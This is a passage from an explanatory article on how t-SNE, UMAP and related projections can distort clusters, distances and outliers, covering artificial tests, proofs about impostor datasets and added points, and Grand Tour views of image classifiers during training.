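smallvis' *three clusters*, a documentation page for a software package that implements t-SNE and several relatives, reports the same results and one more. With 200 points per cluster, a perplexity of 200 restores the correct arrangement.

| Points per cluster | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below 50 | The gaps look about equal |
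| 50 | 50 | The gaps look about right |
| 50 | 100 | The gaps look right, but one cluster is much too small |
| 200 | 2 to 100 | No good map |
| 200 | 200 | The gaps look about right |

The smallvis page also investigates why the cluster shrank. t-SNE uses a separate bandwidth for each point in the original data but a single fixed curve on the map. Replacing that curve with a Gaussian did not help at high perplexities, and neither did adding the separate bandwidths to t-SNE's own curve. Combining the Gaussian with the separate bandwidths, which is close to the original SNE, gave the right picture at almost any perplexity. But this works because the data has as many dimensions as the map. Bandwidths from data with hundreds of dimensions would need adjusting, and it isn't obvious how.

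Real data is harder still, because its clusters usually differ in size but t-SNE uses one perplexity value for the whole map. A value large enough to reveal the gaps around one cluster may be far too small for another. Wattenberg and colleagues concluded that the distance between well-separated clusters on the map may mean nothing.

### Clumps, rings and bent lines

In another test, Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 random points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters. At perplexity 2, the plot appeared to show dramatic clusters.

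Even in noise, each point has a nearest neighbour, although it is only slightly nearer than the rest. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE uses a bandwidth so narrow that a few of the nearest points get nearly all the probability. On the map, those points pull together and are pushed away from the other points, which produces clumps. A user who tries different perplexities until some structure appears could easily settle on this map.

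In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, with roughly equal spaces between them. The map at perplexity 30 reflects this by showing an evenly filled cloud, without the dense centre that people expect of a Gaussian. Wattenberg and colleagues argue that t-SNE conveys this distribution more accurately than any linear projection could.

t-SNE preserves shapes at some settings. A long, thin cloud in 50 dimensions looks long and thin when the perplexity is high enough. Two parallel lines of 75 points also look nearly right over a range of perplexities, but they bow outwards because t-SNE expands crowded regions and the middle of each line is more crowded than its ends.

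In the test of containment, two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions shared the same centre, and one was 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At perplexity 30 the map correctly puts the tight group inside the wide one, but makes the tight group far too large. At perplexity 50 the wide group becomes a ring, which reflects the fact that its points are all about equally far from the tight group. But a ring is one-dimensional, so a reader who saw only this map could conclude that the wide group's points vary along one dimension, when they vary along 50.

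The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, now contains a similar warning about the size, distance and shape of clusters. In its examples, t-SNE recovers two concentric circles at higher perplexities but distorts an S-shaped curve even at high perplexities.

### Repeating the run

t-SNE's random start can also change the result. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a trefoil knot, a single closed loop that winds around itself in three dimensions, five times at perplexity 2. Two runs produced a circle, which is correct in the sense that the knot is one unbroken loop. The other three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five maps were the same apart from being turned or mirrored.

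Running the program several times and believing whatever keeps appearing isn't enough, as Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) show in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They collected 31 datasets with between 100 and 11 million points, including MNIST, word vectors from a language model, brain cells and artificial shapes. They ran UMAP at its default settings 1,000 times on most of the datasets and 10 or 100 times on the largest. They then shifted, turned and scaled each map to fit the first one as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

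t-SNE gave almost the same map on every run for some datasets but not for others. With 200 points on two circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run. Nylund and colleagues dealt with this by aligning all the maps and placing each point at its median position, which revealed the real clusters in the data.

With random points from a single Gaussian, however, the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to any one of them. It still had dense and sparse patches that did not exist in the Gaussian. These came from accidental irregularities in the random sample, which appeared in every map because every run used the same sample. Repeating a run therefore shows how much the program's randomness affects the map, but not whether a different sample would have produced the same pattern.

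Nylund and colleagues therefore changed the data before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and again took the median map. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches and hardly affected the average quality scores. Larger changes made the maps less accurate about near neighbours but generally improved several measures of clusters and large-scale layout. Someone studying a network could similarly map the activation vectors of several samples of inputs.

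These experiments used only UMAP with 15 neighbours, so they don't show how common stable but false patterns are in t-SNE. Nylund and colleagues also designed five ways to display the variation between runs, such as drawing an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves. They did not test whether these displays help readers avoid mistakes.

### Patterns that come from the method

A pattern can also appear across different datasets, in which case it probably comes from the method. In *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, Machado dos Reis (2026) calls this a method's visual signature. t-SNE tends to fill a rough circle with clusters separated by even strips of white space, while UMAP tends to make small, dense clusters with wide gaps. Isomap tends to produce lines. Autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input to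 a few numbers and then reconstruct it, tend to produce streaks radiating from the centre.

Isomap and t-SNE can lead to opposite readings of the same data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Isomap spreads one class over a wide area, while t-SNE packs it tightly. Isomap also makes two other classes overlap, while t-SNE separates them. Someone who saw only one map would have no reason to suspect the other reading.

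Machado dos Reis built ShaRP, a neural network that puts the signature under the user's control by drawing clusters in whatever shape the user picks. When it drew the clusters of MNIST digits as ellipses or rectangles, about 96% of the digits were closest to the centre of their own class. With triangles, about 90% were. Imposing these artificial shapes therefore reduced this score little or not at all, which shows that good separation is no evidence that a cluster's shape is real. The figures don't measure how well ShaRP would discover unknown groups, because it can use class labels to separate the clusters.

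It can be hard to tell a signature from a genuine pattern. COIL-20 is a collection of 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, and t-SNE, UMAP and Isomap all draw many of the objects as rings. These rings are probably real, although the ring in the 2016 containment test was misleading. The way the images were made is better evidence for this than the maps are. The photographers turned each object through a full circle on a turntable in steps of five degrees, so its images should change gradually and form a closed loop. Machado dos Reis doubts that the rings are in the data, because PCA doesn't show them and they can disappear when the t-SNE perplexity changes. But PCA has to draw all 20 objects using the same two directions, so it could easily flatten loops that lie in other directions.

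### Are the examples too simple?

Wattenberg and colleagues consider t-SNE useful to readers who know how to interpret it, and they think people can develop the right intuitions by studying simple cases.

These tests establish that t-SNE can make these errors, but the cases are too simple to show how often it does so in ordinary use. Hardly anyone needs t-SNE for two-dimensional data, and few people would choose a perplexity of 2, the setting that produced the false clusters in noise and the broken knots.

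Small datasets make some things easier for t-SNE. As openTSNE's *Parameter guide* explains, a perplexity of 30 in a dataset of 100 points means that t-SNE preserves each point's distances to about a third of the others, so the overall layout comes out quite well. Among 60,000 digits, the same setting covers 0.05% of them. The equal cluster sizes should appear in other data too, because they follow from the bandwidth search, which works the same way on any data. There is less evidence about the gaps between clusters. The smallvis page describes a repeat of the three-cluster test in ten dimensions that produced much the same distortions, but two directions still held 99% of the variance, so it was hardly a high-dimensional test.

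*Why Can't I See My Clusters* (2025) provides better evidence from a real dataset with eight classes. At the common default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split each class into several pieces. An automatic search found that a perplexity of 606 best kept the classes whole and separate. One class needed a much higher value, about 1,331, but at such high perplexities three of the others no longer formed well-separated clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues had predicted this problem from their three artificial clusters. The search also relied on the class labels, which a person exploring unfamiliar data would not have.

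## Proofs that very different data can give the same map

The tests on artificial data show that t-SNE can make certain errors, but they don't settle what a reader may conclude from a map of unfamiliar data, so mathematicians have looked for general proofs. The first results established that if the data contains well-separated clusters, t-SNE shows them as separate clusters. But a reader usually starts with the map and needs to know whether the clusters on it are also in the data.

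### From clusters in the data to clusters on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program multiplies the neighbour probabilities. They proved that the dots of each cluster contract to a small ball if nearly all of each point's probability falls within its own cluster and is spread fairly evenly there. The speed depends on the product of the exaggeration factor and the step size. If that product is a tenth of the number of points, each step narrows a cluster by about 10%, so 50 steps leave about 0.5% of its original width.

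Two clusters could still contract to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, supplied the proof by tracking the centre of each cluster and showing that the centres stay apart. They counted a cluster as visible if each of its dots is at least twice as far from any dot outside the cluster as from any dot inside it. They called this definition a first attempt because it rules out two parallel lines, which people can also see as two clusters.

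Their guarantee has two main conditions. The first applies within each cluster, which has a typical squared distance b. No two of its points may have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point must be within a squared distance b of just over half of the cluster. The second is that the squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 points, distances between clusters must be at least about 1.4 times the typical distance within them.

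Round Gaussian clusters in many dimensions can meet these conditions even when they overlap considerably. In 10,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian cluster has a radius of about 100, but the centres of neighbouring clusters need to be only about 10 apart, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A random linear projection would need them to be about 100 apart.

The first condition allows no pair of points in a cluster to be much closer together than is typical. Activation vectors will often fail it, because two nearly identical images usually have nearly identical vectors. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) describes experiments by Yang and colleagues (2021) on real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet the conditions. t-SNE failed to show the clusters at any perplexity tested.

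The proofs also describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the normal steps begin. Li and Mossel found in their own experiments that the finished map looked quite different. The proofs typically use an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas ordinary programs use 4 or 12. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that only the product of this factor and the step size matters, and that the standard settings meet the proofs' conditions for up to about 20,000 points.

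Their proof also shows that early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, an older method that finds groups from the links between neighbours. A researcher who gets the same clusters from both methods has therefore not confirmed them independently.

Linderman and Steinerberger also argue that, with suitable settings, the map has as many clusters as the data. But they assume that the data is clustered, which is often what the reader wants to find out.

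### The silhouette score

Noah Bergam, Szymon Snoeck and Nakul Verma studied this reverse question in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Their proofs mainly use the silhouette score to measure how strongly data is clustered.

For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Its score is

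s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. A point equally far from both groups scores 0, and a point closer to another group than to its own has a negative score. The silhouette score of a dataset is the average over all its points, and it lies between −1 and 1. Computing it requires groups from either labels or a clustering program.

Researchers can calculate the silhouette score from the original vectors or from the dots on the map. The two results can differ enormously because t-SNE depends on differences between squared distances, while the silhouette score depends on ratios of distances.

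### Why an added constant disappears

The earlier worked example had a point with two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 16, and a perplexity of 1.5. The ratio of the two neighbour probabilities is

p₁/p₂ = exp(−1/2σ²) / exp(−16/2σ²) = exp(15/2σ²)

Only the difference, 15, appears in the result. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies both weights by exp(−100/2σ²), and this factor cancels when the program divides by the total. The same bandwidth therefore gives the same probabilities and perplexity, so the program's search for a bandwidth ends at the same value.

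| Squared distances | Distances | Bandwidth | Probabilities | Silhouette score if these are a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 16 | 1 and 4 | 2.03 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 101 and 116 | 10.05 and 10.77 | 2.03 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 and 10,016 | 100.005 and 100.080 | 2.03 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.0007 |

In the first row, one neighbour is four times as far away as the other, while in the last row they are almost equally far away. t-SNE treats the two cases identically.

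Real points can have such distances. We can add a constant C to every squared distance in a dataset by giving each point an extra dimension of its own and moving it by √(C/2) along that dimension. Any two points then differ in two additional coordinates, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance. Adding 100, for example, means moving each point by about 7.07. If the dataset has n points, the result always fits in n − 1 dimensions.

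### Impostor data

Bergam and colleagues call a dataset built in this way an impostor. To make one, they take the squared distances between all pairs of real points, scale them down until the largest equals a small number, such as 0.01, and add 1 to each. With 0.01, all the new squared distances lie between 1 and 1.01. Multidimensional scaling then finds points separated by these new distances, which it can match exactly if it has enough dimensions.

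Neither the shrinking nor the adding changes the neighbour probabilities, so the impostor has exactly the same possible final maps as the original at every perplexity, and the same starting layout leads to the same map. But the impostor's silhouette score can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bergam and colleagues also prove the result for two other common measures of clustering, the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

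One demonstration compared measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions with an impostor dataset. The t-SNE maps of the two were nearly indistinguishable, but tables of the distances between all pairs of points looked very different. The table for the real cells had clear blocks, while the impostor's had much weaker contrasts.

The recipe works for any dataset, so every map that t-SNE can produce could also come from points that are almost equally distant from one another. For example, some set of 6,000 points, with all squared distances within 1% of one another, would give the same ten clusters as the famous digit map.

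It also follows that two datasets with almost identical distances between points can give completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, altered the squared distances by at most 1%, and got several maps that looked nothing like one another. Distances in high-dimensional data often fall within a narrow range, so small changes to them can change the map a lot.

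Even one dataset can have many possible maps. Haridas and Murray studied clouds of points that look the same from every direction, such as a single Gaussian. Gradient descent preserves certain symmetries, so a layout that starts with threefold symmetry, for example, keeps it. Using many such symmetries, they constructed infinitely many different maps at which the program could stop, some of which show clusters that the data doesn't have. The last step of their argument depends on two unproven conjectures, and the program might not reach these maps from an ordinary start.

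### One added point

The impostor requires changing every distance, but Bergam and colleagues also showed that adding a single point can change the map. They drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point, which they call a poison point, at the average of the other 400. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot remained almost unchanged.

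This happens because points in high dimensions are closer to their cluster's centre than to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. When the clusters are close together, the average of the whole dataset is nearly as close to each point as its cluster's centre is, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point.

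Perplexity makes this worse. Suppose a point has one neighbour at a squared distance of 2,000 and 399 others at 4,000, and the user has chosen a perplexity of 30. With a narrow bandwidth, the near neighbour would get all the probability and the perplexity would be 1. The program has to widen the bandwidth until the near neighbour gets about 55% and the other 399 points get about 0.1% each. At that width, it hardly affects the probabilities that the point is slightly closer to its own cluster than to the other, so the map is unlikely to separate the two clusters.

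The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points. Bergam and colleagues prove an extreme version of it for a perplexity of 1. They describe one dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and another of equidistant points, with a score of 0. After they add one point to each, the possible t-SNE maps are the same for both datasets.

### Outliers

An outlier is a point far from all the others, such as an input that a network encodes in an unusual way. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that this number can't exceed about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map with many points, whatever its value in the data. An outlier that scores 1,000 in the data would still score at most about 3.27 on the map.

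t-SNE draws isolated points towards the rest of the map because of a feature that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced to help with outliers. It averages the probabilities in both directions, so even the most isolated point has p values that add up to at least 1/2n. On a map of the usual size, a dot ten diameters away from the rest would have q values adding up to only about 1/100n. t-SNE reduces this mismatch by moving the dot inwards.

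In practice, t-SNE draws outliers much closer to the other dots than the theorem requires. In the experiments, it seldom left a gap of more than 0.2 diameters between an outlier and the other dots, and it sometimes put the outlier in the middle of them. PCA roughly preserved the original gaps.

One of these experiments used a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Bergam and colleagues mapped a sample of 5,050 that included 50 frauds. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in, so someone looking for fraud on the t-SNE map would probably have missed them.

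PCA isn't always the better choice. When Bergam and colleagues added up to 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot because they accounted for so much of the variance. t-SNE still showed the two clusters, with the outliers as part of them.

### A test on a language model's own vectors

The BBC experiment is the most relevant to neural networks, because its vectors came from one. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, turned each article into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The t-SNE map grouped the articles by topic.

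They then added 220 artificial vectors, about 10% of the original number, to blur the topics. They first ran k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups and finds the centre of each, with the number of groups set to two. They made each new vector by averaging one of the two centres with ten randomly chosen articles. The new vectors therefore lay between topics and were close to many articles at once.

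After the addition, the map's silhouette score for the five topics fell by about half. Bergam and colleagues calculated the score only from the dots of the real articles, so the fall did not come from counting the new dots. RoBERTa's vectors for the articles had not changed.

In a second version they instead added 1,100 distant outliers, about 50% of the original number. Each lay 0.8 to 1 times the articles' diameter away from the articles. The outliers did not damage the topic clusters, and t-SNE placed them among the clusters. A smaller test with 1,204 articles on three topics showed the same contrast between 120 points of each kind.

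A map of a layer's activation vectors can therefore depend heavily on which inputs the researcher includes, which further supports Rauber and colleagues' warning about poor separation on a map. However, the added vectors did not come from real texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether RoBERTa would ever produce vectors like them. A researcher can check for points that have this effect by counting how often each vector is another's nearest neighbour.

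### How far the criticism reaches

Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so each point in the impostor has the same nearest neighbour, the same second-nearest, and so on, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. A program that gave each point the label of its nearest neighbour would make the same mistakes on both datasets. People who defend t-SNE as a picture of neighbourhoods, as Lause, Berens and Kobak do, can reasonably say that the map is faithful to both datasets. The proof refutes the stronger reading that tight, widely separated clusters on the map mean tight, widely separated clusters in the data.

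Ignoring the constant can also be useful. Suppose a dataset has a few informative dimensions and 1,000 dimensions of independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The noise adds about 2,000 to every squared distance, typically varying by about 90. Most of what it adds is therefore a constant, which t-SNE removes. Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions and found that the map looked much the same throughout, although the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew.

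Whether t-SNE exaggerated those clusters depends on what counts as a cluster. Judged by distance, the two groups were barely separated in 4,000 dimensions, and the paper's title reflects this view. But the points did come from two different sources, and the map would help a researcher discover this. For someone studying a network, it matters both which inputs a layer distinguishes and how large that distinction is compared with everything else the layer encodes. The t-SNE map gives evidence only about which inputs the layer distinguishes.

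The impostor's most serious limitation is that it always needs exactly n − 1 dimensions. A layer with 512 units therefore can't contain an exact impostor of 10,000 points, although noise may produce an approximate one. Impostors are also easy to detect. As the added constant grows, the share of variance in the best two PCA directions approaches 2/(n − 1), which is less than 0.1% for the blood cells. The silhouette score of the original vectors also reveals the problem if the researcher has groups to test.

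Many people run PCA before t-SNE. The constant is spread evenly over all the directions, so PCA removes most of it. Bergam and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. The maps of the original and altered data were no longer identical, but they still looked similar even when the two datasets had very different silhouette scores.

The added point is also artificial, because points sampled from the two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions almost never lie near their average. These experiments show how badly a map can fail, but they don't estimate how often maps of real networks fail.

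Li and Mossel tried to answer the objection that such failures need specially designed data. They proved that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best-scoring map puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. They then removed a thin band around the equator, leaving two caps. The collapse still occurs, although the guarantee by Arora and colleagues suggests that the caps should be visible. In Li and Mossel's experiments, t-SNE mostly collapsed the points but kept the caps separate on closer inspection, although the arrangement within each cap was unreliable. The proof uses the same fixed bandwidth for every point instead of a perplexity, and it applies only to the best possible map, which the program may not find.

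### Does UMAP have the same problems?

Bergam and colleagues also ran the main experiments with UMAP, and describe the results as preliminary. UMAP's maps of the blood cells and their impostor were much the same, though some clusters changed position. An inexact match makes sense, because UMAP's formula exactly cancels a constant added to the distances, but not one added to their squares. On the slightly altered equidistant points, UMAP's maps varied as widely as t-SNE's.

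Adding a single point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid outliers, tending to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edge. With the BBC articles, this sometimes made the topics harder to separate. Switching from t-SNE to UMAP doesn't solve these problems, although a user who suspects that one or two points are distorting a t-SNE map could sensibly try UMAP as a check.

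### Limits on every flat map

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked whether any possible method could do better. They considered only which data points are neighbours, not the distances between them. They count a map as good if there is some radius r such that all neighbours are closer than r and all other pairs are at least αr apart. If α is 1, a reader could recover every neighbour relation by measuring distances on the map. A smaller α allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

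This can be impossible when the data form a star, in which one point is a neighbour of all the others but the others are not neighbours of one another. On a page, at most five dots can lie within r of a central dot while staying more than r apart, because the angle between any two of them, seen from the centre, must be more than 60 degrees. The 400 points that share an added point as their nearest neighbour nearly form such a star.

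Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of n. This holds for any way of measuring distance, even with considerable overlap. In Euclidean space, recovering every relation exactly takes at least about n/15 dimensions for nearly all patterns, which means more than six dimensions for 100 points.

These results are less damaging to ordinary maps than they first appear. "Almost all patterns" means random patterns in which each point neighbours about half the others, but real neighbour lists are short. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the n/15 limit no longer applies and a multiple of log n dimensions is enough. The logarithmic limit also grows very slowly. A flat page counts as 3 on the scale that Snoeck and colleagues use for dimension, and for α = 1 their explicit formula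 for random patterns exceeds 3 only above about a million points. Smaller datasets may still need more than a flat page, but the proof doesn't establish this.

In random patterns with many links inside each cluster and fewer between clusters, the number of dimensions still has to grow with log n if some links inside the clusters are missing. If all the members of a cluster are neighbours of one another, the number only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of clusters when α is 1 or less, but it has to grow with log n when α is above 1, because the map must then leave a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. These limits are compatible with the earlier guarantees, which cover the visible separation of whole clusters but not the neighbours of individual points.

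Snoeck and colleagues leave open what happens with data that varies smoothly along a few directions, as images of digits roughly do. They also leave open what share of the neighbour relations a two-dimensional map could preserve if it didn't have to preserve them all. A researcher can measure the share that a particular map preserves with the local score that de Bodt and colleagues used.

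## Watching a small image classifier learn

The artificial datasets had known answers but did not come from a neural network. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) used a real digit classifier, which they knew had learned two of the ten digits much later than the other eight. They could therefore check whether a map of its outputs showed the delay.

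### Two digits that the network learned late

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 99 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The network's last layer, called softmax, turns ten scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

output for class i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With only three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People usually read these numbers as the network's confidence in each answer.

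Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss fell as expected, except that around epochs 14 and 21 the curve went almost flat and then dropped again. Li and colleagues explained this by drawing a separate curve for each digit, which showed that the network started to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21.

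The overall curve hides this because it is an average. If eight digits have a loss of 0.1 and the 1s and 7s still have a loss of 3, the average is 0.68. It falls to 0.39 when the network learns the 1s and to 0.1 when it learns the 7s. The drops show that the network improved, but not on which images.

Curves for each class are easy to draw and work very well here, but somebody has to think of drawing them, and they need labels. If the network had been late to learn sevens with a crossbar, no curve would have shown them separately, because they have no label of their own. That is a reason to plot the outputs for all the images at once. Plotting the ten outputs two at a time would take 45 scatterplots, so a researcher would normally use t-SNE or UMAP instead.

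### Why t-SNE and UMAP hardly show the event

Li and colleagues mapped the ten outputs around these epochs with t-SNE, UMAP and Dynamic t-SNE, a variant that reduces how far dots move between successive maps. The event is hard to find on any of the maps, even for a viewer who knows which digits to watch. On the UMAP maps, the 1s form a cluster at the bottom at epoch 13 and a tentacle-like shape at epoch 14.

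Li and colleagues explain the failure with a principle they call data-visual correspondence, which says that a small change in the data should make a small change in the picture, and a large change should be easy to see. At epoch 14 the outputs changed a lot for one digit and little for the others, yet all the dots on the map moved dramatically. The network had begun to settle by epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different maps at epochs 30, 31 and 32, and continued to do so until the end of training.

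In t-SNE, each dot's position depends on all the others, so moving the 1s changes the forces on every dot. Separate runs can also produce different layouts from the same data.

There is probably another reason, which would remain even if the maps were steadier. Suppose the network gives two images of a 1 almost the same wrong output at epoch 13 and almost the same correct output at epoch 14. The images are close neighbours at both epochs, so a method that preserves neighbours can draw a neat cluster of 1s before the network recognises any of them.

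The jumping depends partly on the settings. Li and colleagues accept that Dynamic t-SNE reduces it, and starting each map from the previous epoch's layout would presumably reduce it too.

### The Grand Tour

Their alternative is the Grand Tour, a moving linear projection that Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985. The program rotates the cloud of points by a small angle in the ten-dimensional space, projects it onto the screen, and repeats this many times a second. Given enough time, the viewer would see the cloud from every side.

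In each frame, every output k has a pair of weights, aₖ and bₖ. An image with outputs p₁ to p₁₀ appears at

x = Σ pₖaₖ, y = Σ pₖbₖ

The squares of the ten a's must add up to 1, and so must the squares of the b's. The products aₖbₖ must add up to 0. These conditions make the picture an orthogonal projection, without stretching or slanting.

A dot's position depends only on its own ten outputs and the current weights. If the viewer pauses the rotation and steps through the epochs, the 1s move across the screen at epoch 14, while images whose outputs stay the same stay still. Li and colleagues report that both events are easy to see this way.

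Linear projections only partly satisfy the principle, because they can shorten a movement just as PCA shortens distances. If the weights for 1 and 8 are equal, an image whose output switches from 8 to 1 does not move. The rotation helps because it soon makes the two weights differ.

PCA would also give a steady picture, but its choice of view would be largely arbitrary for these outputs. If a network classifies equal numbers of ten digits with full confidence, its outputs vary equally in nine directions, and any two of those directions account for only 22% of the variance.

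### Handles that the user can drag

An image that the network assigns to class k with 100% confidence appears at exactly (aₖ, bₖ). Li and colleagues draw a handle there for each class, and the user can drag it to change the projection. The other handles may also have to move so that the projection stays orthogonal.

Steering by hand is an older idea. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) describes an early system, PRIM-9, in which users rotated the coordinate axes themselves. The new step here is to apply it to a layer whose axes all have names anyone can understand.

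Li and colleagues show the benefit with a second classifier, trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. It sometimes confuses sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Suppose a user drags those three handles to the corners of a triangle and leaves the other seven at the centre. The conditions on the weights allow the following arrangement:

| Network's output | Position on the map | Where that is |
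|---|---|---|
| Sandal 1 | (0, 0.82) | Top corner |
| Sneaker 1 | (−0.71, −0.41) | Left corner |
| Ankle boot 1 | (0.71, −0.41) | Right corner |
| Sandal ½, sneaker ½ | (−0.35, 0.20) | Middle of an edge |
| Sneaker ½, ankle boot ½ | (0, −0.41) | Middle of an edge |
| One third each | (0, 0) | Centre |
| Trouser 1 | (0, 0) | Centre |

Every dot is a weighted average of the handles, so a viewer can see how the network divided its confidence. The sides of this triangle are 1.41 long, the same as the distance between the corners in the full ten dimensions, so these three classes are not distorted. In the last row, however, a trouser that the network classified with complete confidence lands in the same place as a shoe it could not classify at all, so the viewer needs to colour or hide the other classes.

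On the real data, most of the shoes between classes fall near the edges between sandal and sneaker and between sneaker and ankle boot. Few fall between sandal and ankle boot, and the centre is almost empty, so the network's uncertainty is usually between two kinds of shoe. Earlier in training, at epochs 5 and 10, some dots also lay near the centre, so some of the uncertainty was among all three.

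Even after training, the dots for pullovers, coats and shirts fill the inside of the triangle as well as its edges, which means that the network often divides its confidence among all three. t-SNE wrongly split the shoes into separate clusters, which Li and colleagues say may have been due to a badly chosen setting. UMAP separated the three kinds of shoe from the other clothes but did not show whether the network was confusing two of them or all three.

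A table of classification errors gives a partial check. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, published one for a much larger network trained on the same pictures. Adding the errors in both directions gives these totals:

| Pair of classes | Errors among 2,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Sandal and sneaker | 23 |
| Sneaker and ankle boot | 51 |
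| Sandal and ankle boot | 7 |
| Pullover and coat | 98 |
| Pullover and shirt | 98 |
| Coat and shirt | 112 |

The pattern is the same, with one rare pair among the shoes and none among the tops. But the table counts only final answers. A hundred coats that the network took for shirts could be two-way or three-way cases, and the table can't distinguish between them. The triangle helps to do so because it shows the network's outputs.

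### Overfitting and the step from layer to layer

A network overfits when it learns its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. Because the projection stays fixed while the data changes, Li and colleagues could show training and test images side by side from the same angle. With MNIST, both sets moved directly to the correct corners and settled after about 50 epochs. With CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, most training images settled in their corners while the test images kept swinging, and the two sets still looked different at epoch 99.

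Comparing training and test loss would reveal overfitting with less effort, but the animation also shows which images are unstable and which classes they move between, such as cats and dogs, or aeroplanes and ships.

Following images through successive layers is harder, because each layer has its own axes. For example, a layer of two units might multiply both coordinates of every dot by −1, which only rotates the cloud by half a turn. But if an animation slides every dot straight to its new position, the cloud collapses into the centre and comes out on the other side.

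Li and colleagues avoid this with the singular value decomposition, which breaks multiplication by any table of weights into a rotation, a stretch or squeeze along each axis, and another rotation. The Grand Tour is already rotating the cloud, so the program can treat both rotations as changes in the viewing angle and animate only the stretching. After aligning the layers this way, they traced the separation of shoes from other clothes back to layer 5.

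They justify the method by arguing that rotations matter much less than the other operations. That is true of the cloud's shape but less clear for the network's calculation. Many networks, including theirs, follow a linear step with a function that replaces every negative number with zero. A rotation before that function changes which numbers are negative, and therefore which ones become zero.

The choice of layer also matters. Li and colleagues gradually altered 89 images of 8s until the network classified them as 0s. In the softmax outputs, the altered images ended up with the genuine 0s. In the scores just before softmax, they stopped near the boundary between the two classes and formed a separate group. Softmax hides this difference because its output barely changes once one class's score is far ahead of the others. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives an output of 0.993, so a larger lead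 can add at most 0.007.

### What t-SNE shows across the layers

Hoyt and Owen used t-SNE on hidden layers, where it is more useful than on ten named outputs. For Fashion-MNIST they used ResNet50, which they count as having 177 layers, and mapped the test images at 16 points in the network. They reduced each layer's activation vectors to 50 dimensions with PCA and used the same random seed every time to make the maps easier to compare.

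Trousers were already separate at layer 17. Sandals separated from the other shoes by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts separated from one another only near the end, at layer 173. On a CIFAR-10 network, cats and dogs stayed connected until the last layer.

The most interesting change was in the bags, which formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49, one of purses with a raised handle and one of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and looked like a single cluster by layer 163 or 173. The network is not trained to distinguish kinds of bag, so it makes sense that the difference fades.

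Hoyt and Owen then checked this with a linear method. For each class, they found the direction along which its activation vectors vary most and drew a histogram of the images' positions along it. The histogram for bags had two peaks in the middle layers, and these nearly touched in the last layer. But the bags at the two ends still looked completely different, so the network had kept some of the distinction, even though the t-SNE map might suggest it was lost. The histogram for sandals also had two peaks in the middle layers, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled ones, which t-SNE had not shown as separate groups.

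### Choosing the views in advance

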